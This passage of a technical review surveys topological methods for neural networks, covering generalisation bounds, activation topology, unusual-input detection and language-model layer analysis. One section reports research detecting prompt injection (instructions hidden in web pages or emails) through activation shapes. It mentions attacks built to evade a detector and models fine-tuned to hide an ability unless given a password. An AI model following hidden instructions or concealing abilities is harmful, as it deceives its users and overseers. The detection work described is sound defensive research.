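For the two classification tasks, the ratio ranks networks better than either dimension. The sign of its correlation shows only that a higher ratio goes with a smaller gap. The ratio predicts little on the house-price task, so confounding by it cannot explain every correlation. The negative value for AlexNet contradicts an earlier study and comes from a few networks with high learning rates, high dimensions and small gaps. Tan and colleagues could not explain why these networks behave this way.

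They then fixed the batch size and controlled statistically for the learning rate. For most batch sizes, the correlation between the ordinary dimension and the gap was no longer significant, while the correlation for the loss-based dimension stayed significant more often. A non-significant result is weak evidence that no link remains, since each batch size has only six learning rates. But they also used a separate test based on conditional mutual information, and found both dimensions to be independent of the gap on MNIST after accounting for the settings.

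Two further experiments changed the gap by other means. In one, networks started from deliberately bad initial weights generalised worse, but neither dimension was correspondingly higher for a five-layer network on MNIST or a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In the other, Tan and colleagues varied a network's width, and neither dimension tracked the gap correctly.

These results undermine the dimension as a general predictor, but they don't disprove Birdal and colleagues' theorem, because a network can have a low dimension and a large gap that is still within the bound. Tan and colleagues did not test the tree length. It did much better than the dimension in Andreeva and colleagues' experiments, but those varied only the learning rate and batch size, and training from bad initial weights would be a stricter test.

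### Why tight bounds need assumptions

Better proofs alone cannot make these bounds tight in every case. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) calls a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. The paper proves that no bound computed only from the trained network and its training set can be uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting, where the training set is too small to determine the right answer.

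A formula that uses only a network and its training set cannot always predict the network's error. Suppose there are 100 possible inputs, all equally likely, and a network has fitted the labels of 50. On the other 50, its answers may all be right, or the true labels may be coin flips. Its error over all 100 inputs is 0% in the first case and about 25% in the second. The network and the training set can be identical in both cases, so the formula must give the same estimate for both. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 12.5%, which is off by about 12.5 points in either case.

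The general theorem gives the same figure. It uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of networks can label in every possible way. If the training set is no larger than half the VC dimension, every estimate of the error is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points for a large share of combinations of algorithm and data source.

Knowing the learning algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain rich families of problems well, no generalisation bound for it can be tight on all data. In one such family, the task is to tell whether an even or odd number of selected bits are 1. If an algorithm learns enough of these problems, any estimate of its generalisation can be off by 25 percentage points.

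Hulls, margins and persistence diagrams of activations depend only on the trained network and its training set, so the first argument applies to them. It does not apply to a held-out test set, which supplies new labels. If these measures predict the gap accurately, it is because of regularities in real images and in how ordinary training works, and a tight guarantee would have to state those regularities as assumptions. Gastpar and colleagues recommend bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and data, and acknowledge that other researchers interpret their results differently.

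### Topology of activations

None of these theorems bounds the generalisation gap in terms of the persistent homology of activations. Chuang and colleagues' bound comes closest, because it depends on distances between activation vectors, but it does not use their topology. In 2024, Andreeva and colleagues described research on the topology of layers and trained networks as "almost exclusively empirical".

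A theorem about the functional graph would also have to deal with a problem like the rescaling of output margins. Replacing every neuron in a hidden layer with two near-copies, each with half the original outgoing weights, hardly changes the network's outputs or its generalisation gap. But each pair of copies merges at a distance close to 0, so the average death of components in that layer roughly halves. The average death therefore cannot bound the gap without a correction for redundant neurons or an assumption about how training distributes information among neurons.

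## What the same summaries show about unusual inputs and language models

Persistent homology can also describe what a network does to its data, whether or not it helps predict the generalisation gap. In the row cloud, where each input is a point, two classes may start out tangled like the links of a chain. A network that classifies them perfectly has to untangle them by its last hidden layer, because a flat boundary separates the classes there.

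### Components and loops across the layers

In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) followed this process on artificial data whose topology they knew. In their first dataset, one class fills nine small disks and the other fills the rest of a larger disk around them, so the second class has nine holes. The second dataset has nine pairs of interlocking rings, and the third has nine sets of nested spheres. For each network design, they trained at least 30 networks until training accuracy was 100% and the error on new points was about 0.01%. They then counted the components, loops and cavities of a class at every layer.

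A layer stretches some regions and shrinks others, so distances can't be compared directly between layers. Naitzat and colleagues therefore joined each point to its nearest neighbours and measured distance as the number of steps between points in the resulting graph. They chose the number of neighbours and the scale that gave the correct counts for the input data, and used the same values at every layer.

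By the last layer, nearly every class had become a single component without holes. Networks with ReLU neurons simplified the data fastest. Leaky ReLU, which passes on a fifth of a negative input instead of zero, was slower. Tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, was the slowest and occasionally increased the counts. In shallower networks, most of the simplification happened in the last few layers.

The same order appeared on MNIST. Naitzat and colleagues reduced each image to 50 principal components and trained networks with ten layers of ten neurons to tell zeros from other digits. The table gives the total number of components, loops and cavities in the cloud of zeros at the finest of three scales.

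| Activation function | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 525 | 356 | 145 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 182 | 16 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 106 | 6 | 1 |

The result depends on which of the three scales is used. At the coarsest, the zeros already form a single component in the input, so there is nothing to simplify.

Naitzat and colleagues explain the differences by whether a layer is invertible. If the weights and activation function are invertible, a layer can bend the cloud but cannot tear it or glue parts together. ReLU is not invertible and can collapse a whole region to one point. They suggest that tanh, which is invertible, changes the topology only through rounding errors. But leaky ReLU is also invertible, and it simplified the data much faster than tanh. The use of finite samples may be part of the explanation, because a layer that squeezes two clumps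 close together can join them in the graph of neighbours even if the underlying shapes stay separate.

All the networks trained on artificial data generalised almost perfectly, so these experiments cannot show whether faster simplification goes with a smaller generalisation gap. A network that had memorised random labels might simplify its training data similarly.

### Detecting unusual inputs

One can examine a single input by building a graph from the network's connections and that input's activations. The strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight times the activation of the neuron it comes from. One then tracks the components as in neural persistence, except that every input has its own graph.

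*Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017) outlined the idea of using such graphs to detect adversarial images, which have been altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. To test how much the graphs reveal about the original image, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a support vector machine to classify images using only the connections in these components and the components' lifetimes. It correctly classified 80% to 89% of ordinary images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It also recovered the true class of 70% to 83% of altered images, all of which the network itself had misclassified.

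Gebhart and colleagues conclude that the alterations disturb the structures that the original image activates, rather than activate those typical of the wrong class. This helps explain how the attacks work, but recovering an image's true class is a different task from detecting that it was altered. Depending on the network, 80% to 100% of altered images had more connections in their components than the originals did, but a detector could not use that comparison directly because it would not have the original image.

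Because the alterations are small, a classifier that doesn't use the network might also recover the true class. Running k-nearest neighbours directly on the altered images would be an easy control.

Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, developed a score for detecting inputs unlike the training data. It works in four steps.

1. For each pair of adjacent layers, build the input's graph and find its maximum spanning tree, which connects all the neurons through the strongest possible connections.
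2. Sort the tree's connection strengths from largest to smallest.
3. Compare this list with the average list for training inputs of the class that the network predicts. The distance is the root-mean-square difference between entries in the same position.
4. Average the distances over the layers.

If the average list for cats is 6, 4, 2 and a new image classified as a cat gives 9, 4, 2, the distance is $\sqrt{9/3}$, or about 1.7. Because the lists are sorted, the score compares the strengths of the connections without regard to which connections have them.

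Lacombe and colleagues compared the score with a baseline that flags an input if the network's confidence in its prediction is low. The next table shows the results for a network trained on CIFAR-10. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Unusual images | Low confidence, AUC (%) | Topological Uncertainty, AUC (%) |
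|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.9 | 86.4 |
| MNIST | 58.3 | 94.7 |
| SVHN | 27.6 | 65.8 |
| Textures | 32.6 | 57.3 |
| Uniform noise | 31.8 | 80.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.2 | 88.2 |

Even the better scores leave many errors. When the threshold is set so that the detector correctly classifies 95% of one kind of image, it misclassifies 19% of the other kind in the Gaussian noise test and 90% in the textures test.

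The topological score beats the baseline, which flags low confidence, in every comparison. But on SVHN and textures the baseline's AUC was far below 50%, which means that the network was usually more confident on unusual images than on familiar ones. Flagging high confidence instead would have given 72.4% on SVHN and 67.4% on textures, which is better than the topological score. On two datasets of molecular graphs, Topological Uncertainty had an AUC of at least 99.8%, while flagging low confidence scored between 1.1% and 1.7% in three of four tests. Flagging high confidence would have given more than 98% in those three. The topological score is still more dependable, because one could not have known in advance that the baseline needed reversing. But the comparison does not show that topology is necessary. Unusually large activations make every connection stronger, so the average size of the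 activations in each layer would be a fairer baseline.

Lacombe and colleagues also used the score to choose between networks. They trained 45 networks, each to tell two MNIST digits apart, and gave them unlabelled images of a pair of digits. The five networks with the lowest average scores were 14.8 points more accurate on these images than the five with the highest. Ranking the networks by confidence gave a difference of 6.6 points. In this experiment, the score was used to predict accuracy on particular new data, which the networks may not have been trained to classify, rather than the generalisation gap.

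### The generalisation gap of a language model

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its training loss is low if it gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next. Developers train large models mostly on web text, and use much of it only about once.

This makes the usual gap hard to interpret. Let $w_t$ be the model's weights just before training step $t$, and let $z_t$ be the text used in that step. If $z_t$ is a fresh random sample, the weights do not depend on it yet, so

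$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w_t, z_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(w_t)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on that text and $R$ the expected loss on new text from the same source. The training loss recorded at each step is therefore already an estimate of test loss, and the expected gap between them is zero, however well or badly the model performs. An image classifier that passes over 50,000 photographs a hundred times is different, because after the first pass its weights depend on every photograph.

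One can still measure the loss on the training text after training, and it may be lower than on new text, especially for passages the model has memorised because they occurred many times. But duplicates also make it hard to find a clean test set, since a supposedly new page may quote or copy one from the training data. Most users also care about correct answers or working code, which a small difference in next-token loss does not measure. The ordinary gap between training and test performance becomes meaningful again when someone fine-tunes a model for several passes over a small labelled dataset.

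Most research on the topology of language models is about predicting something other than generalisation, such as whether a prompt contains hidden instructions, whether a document supports an answer, or which layers can be removed. Each case in PGDL is a trained network, but in this research it is usually a prompt, a batch of prompts or an answer. So high accuracy on these tasks is not evidence that topology predicts generalisation.

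### Following prompts through the layers

*Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) applies persistent homology to the row clouds of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia, in versions with about seven or eight billion parameters. Each point is the activation vector of a prompt's last token, which can carry information about the whole prompt because the model uses it to predict what comes next. Most of the results come from sets of 500 prompts.

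Ordinary persistent homology describes each layer separately, so it cannot show whether a loop at layer 10 is the same as one at layer 11. Gardinazzi and colleagues use zigzag persistence, which tracks features through a sequence of complexes that can lose simplices as well as gain them.

1. At each layer, join every prompt to its four nearest neighbours, and fill in triangles and higher-dimensional simplices as in a Vietoris–Rips complex.
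2. Between each pair of adjacent layers, insert the complex of simplices that both layers have in common.
3. Follow each loop through this sequence, recording the layers at which it appears and disappears.

Suppose four prompts form a ring at layers 10, 11 and 12, and at layer 13 two opposite prompts become neighbours. The new edge splits the ring into two filled triangles, so the loop that appeared at layer 10 disappears at layer 13. Lifetimes here are measured in layers rather than distance. A long-lived loop means that its prompts kept roughly the same relative positions.

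All four models showed a similar pattern. Many short-lived loops formed in the early layers, and loops that formed in the middle layers tended to last longest. After that, fewer loops formed, and the last two or three layers rearranged the prompts again. To test whether these phases matter, Gardinazzi and colleagues removed five adjacent layers at a time and measured accuracy on Winogrande, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. Removing early layers reduced accuracy almost to chance, while removing layers after the middle had little effect, except near the end.

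This suggested a rule for shrinking a model. For each layer, they computed how likely its loops were to exist in other layers, giving most weight to nearby layers, and removed the layers where this value was within 10% of its maximum. They compared the rule with two methods that remove the layers whose input and output activations are most similar. These two methods removed the same layers as each other when set to remove the same number. The table gives accuracy in per cent on Winogrande, HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and MMLU (a broad set of exam questions).

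| Model | Test | Full model | Topological rule | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | MMLU | 45.7 | 37.4 | 44.0 |
| Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 58.5 | 44.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama 2 | Winogrande | 74.4 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3 | MMLU | 65.1 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3 | HellaSwag | 61.4 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3 | Winogrande | 77.1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Mistral | MMLU | 62.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Mistral | HellaSwag | 62.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 |
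| Mistral | Winogrande | 77.4 | 66.5 | 63.8 |
| Pythia | HellaSwag | 49.7 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| Pythia | Winogrande | 63.3 | 55.7 | 58.1 |

The topological rule does better in five comparisons, equally well in three and worse in three. Its average accuracy is about 0.9 points higher, but 0.5 points lower without Mistral's result on MMLU. Gardinazzi and colleagues call the two approaches comparable, which seems right. However, the similarity methods are simpler. The models lost between 6 and 26 points of accuracy under the topological rule.

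They also noticed that models with more persistent loops in their middle layers tended to perform worse, with Pythia at one extreme and Mistral at the other. This comes closest to using a language model's topology as a complexity measure. But even a perfect ranking of four models would occur by chance one time in 24, and the models also differ in training data and design.

*Hidden Holes* (2024) tracks how topology changes as a language model trains, whereas Gardinazzi and colleagues studied only finished models. Its point clouds consist of the activations recorded for individual sentences, and its summary counts the holes in them, giving more weight to higher-dimensional holes.

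### Prompts with hidden instructions

A language model that reads a web page or email may follow instructions an attacker has hidden in it. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, looked for traces of such attacks in the row clouds of six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They also studied models fine-tuned to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password.

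As in the previous study, each point is the activation vector of a prompt's last token. At each layer, Fay and colleagues drew 64 batches of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 batches of 4,096 prompts with hidden instructions. They computed the components and loops of each batch and summarised them with 41 statistics, such as the average death and the number of loops. They discarded statistics that correlated strongly with others, then trained a logistic regression on the rest to tell the two kinds of batch apart. It classified every test batch correctly for all six models and at every layer reported.

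Components merged later in the attacked batches, which means the prompts were farther apart. There were usually fewer loops, and they formed later and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression, although the cloud as a whole was more spread out. In the largest model, however, the number of loops rose at some layers and fell at others, and in two other models one of the loop statistics changed in the opposite direction at layer 32.

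Fay and colleagues tested the simpler methods on single prompts rather than batches, so the results are not directly comparable. They trained linear classifiers on Mistral's activation vectors for single prompts. The best classifier, linear discriminant analysis, correctly classified 99.5% of prompts at the first layer and 100% at the other four layers tested. That is arguably more impressive than 100% on batches, because averaging over 4,096 prompts makes even a tiny difference easy to detect. Suppose attacked prompts are longer on average by a tenth of a standard deviation. A threshold on length would classify single prompts correctly only 52% of the time. But the standard deviation of a batch's average length is 64 times smaller than that of a single prompt's length, so the same threshold would classify batches correctly about 99.9% of the time.

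The batches also overlap. The collection has about 62,000 prompts, but 128 batches of 4,096 contain over 500,000, so a typical prompt appears in about eight batches, and test batches must share most of their prompts with training batches. The perfect scores show that the two collections have different shapes, but not that the method would detect attacks from another source. However, Fay and colleagues report that the pattern persisted in a separate collection that includes attacks designed to evade an activation-based detector.

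Fay and colleagues stress that they want to interpret the difference, and that their method complements linear classifiers. A simpler summary might also be enough for this purpose. The average death of components was the most important statistic at every layer of Mistral, and it equals the average edge length of a minimum spanning tree. The average distance from a prompt to its nearest neighbour would be a natural control.

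Fay and colleagues also analysed prompts one at a time, as a security filter has to. They treated each neuron as a point in a plane, with its activations at two consecutive layers as coordinates. Most points lie near the diagonal, because activations usually change little from one layer to the next, but neurons that change more can form loops. In Mistral, the total lifetime of these loops was larger for clean prompts in early layers and for attacked prompts in deeper ones, with a clear divergence around layer 12. The difference disappeared when Fay and colleagues shuffled the neurons, so it depends on how individual neurons change between layers. These results are averages over 1,000 prompts of each kind, so they do not show how accurately a detector could classify a single prompt.

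### Attention graphs and unsupported answers

Language models sometimes produce false or unsupported statements, known as hallucinations. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) try to detect answers that the documents in the prompt do not support. They use attention weights instead of activation vectors. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads. For each token, a head averages information from that token and earlier ones, using non-negative attention weights that add up to 1.

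For each attention head, Bazarova and colleagues build a graph with tokens as nodes. The distance between two tokens is $1 - w$, where $w$ is the attention weight from one to the other. They then set all distances between prompt tokens to zero and add up the deaths of the components. The total equals the length of the shortest set of edges that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. They divide this total by the number of answer tokens.

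Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first token's strongest link is to a prompt token, with a weight of 0.6, so it connects at a distance of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The second token's strongest link is to the first answer token, with a weight of 0.5, so it connects at a distance of 0.5. The score is the mean of these distances, (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45. If the first token's strongest link to the prompt had a weight of only 0.1, and the second token's links to the prompt were no stronger, the score would be (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. A high score means the answer depends little on the prompt in that head.

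Only some heads are useful, so Bazarova and colleagues rank the heads on a small set of labelled answers and average the score over at most ten heads. Some heads worked best on several datasets. The table gives the AUC in per cent for two models, alongside that of the best of eight non-topological methods on each dataset.

| Dataset | Mistral, topological | Mistral, best other | Llama 2, topological | Llama 2, best other |
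|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (long answers) | 76 | 68 | 65 | 65 |
| CNN/DM and recent news (summaries) | 60 | 60 | 56 | 60 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 89 | 86 | 90 | 76 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 96 | 92 | 87 | 75 |
| XSum (very short summaries) | 66 | 71 | 68 | 64 |

The topological score wins six of the ten comparisons, ties two and loses two. The best alternative varies by dataset, but maximum entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about its own tokens, is the best overall for both models. It averages 69% on Mistral and 64% on Llama 2, against 77% and 73% for the topological score. This is better evidence for a topological method than the perfect scores on batches of prompts, because the method has to judge individual answers and the baselines are tested on the same task.

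The comparison still favours the topological score in two ways. The score uses labelled answers to choose heads, while maximum entropy needs none. Some alternatives also compare several answers to the same question, and in this table they use only one to five additional answers, to keep the running times similar. They might do better with their standard setting of 20 answers.

The topology is also very simple, since the score uses only connected components. A close control would take each answer token's strongest attention weight to any earlier token, subtract it from 1 and average over the answer. Like the spanning tree, these links connect every answer token to the prompt, so this average can never be lower than the topological score. If the control detected hallucinations equally well, the spanning tree would be unnecessary.

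The score measures whether an answer draws on the prompt, not whether it is true. It should therefore be low when an answer repeats an error from a document in the prompt, and it may be high when an answer adds a correct fact from the model's training.

*HalluZig* (2026) uses zigzag persistence to follow attention graphs from layer to layer. It trains a classifier on the resulting features, according to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), so it needs labelled examples too. *HalluZig* reports better results than strong baselines, and good performance on models other than those used for training. Its main drawback is the time needed to compute persistent homology for long texts. The survey also describes LapEigvals, which summarises each attention graph by the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes it. Comparing the two would help show whether persistent homology adds anything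 to simpler summaries of the same graphs.

### Reasoning traces

Many language models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) and *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) apply topology to these reasoning traces. The second paper turns the text of a trace into a cloud of points and reports that traces with fewer persistent components tend to be more coherent. It interprets loops as comparisons between alternatives, and suggests that good reasoning explores widely before bringing the ideas together.

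One example has six steps for planning a weekend. The points representing these steps form one component and one loop, which the paper describes as repeated trade-offs between study, exercise and relaxation. This is weak evidence because six points can form a loop by chance.

Trace length is a likely confounder. A longer trace has more points, so it starts with more components. If a model writes more when it reasons poorly, a high component count could correlate with poor reasoning even if the arrangement of the points were irrelevant. The number of steps would therefore be the first baseline to try, followed by the average distance between consecutive steps.

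### Hulls of features in a vision model

Attention also gives convex hulls a role that does not depend on class labels. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) studies DINO, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. DINO computes an activation vector for each patch of an image, and the paper proposes that each vector is a mixture of a few archetypes, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures.

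The proposal follows from how attention works. Attention weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the output of a head lies in the convex hull of the vectors it averages. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads, so the result lies in the Minkowski sum of their hulls, which is the set of all points we can get by adding one point from each hull.

For example, suppose one head averages (0, 0) and (2, 0), and another averages (0, 0) and (0, 1). The hulls are a horizontal and a vertical segment, and their Minkowski sum is a rectangle. From the point (1, 0.25), we can work out that the first head was halfway along its segment and the second a quarter of the way. If both segments were horizontal, the sum would be a longer horizontal segment, and we could no longer recover the two mixtures from a single point.

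On this account, a concept corresponds to a convex region, as in Gärdenfors's theory of natural concepts. A common alternative treats each concept as a direction in activation space. If "brown" is a direction, moving farther along it always makes a patch browner, but if "brown" is a region, moving too far leaves the region.

The corners of these hulls are a few archetypes, and the patches are mixtures of them, whereas the class hulls that Jia and colleagues computed had every training input as a corner. A useful test is whether a few archetypes reconstruct the activations as accurately as the same number of directions. Checking only that the patches lie inside the hull is not enough, because any finite cloud fits inside the hull of points placed far enough away. An untrained transformer should serve as a control, because its attention heads also produce weighted averages. Trained or not,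 a transformer also adds the outputs of other layers to those averages, so the full activation vector may not keep the hull structure.
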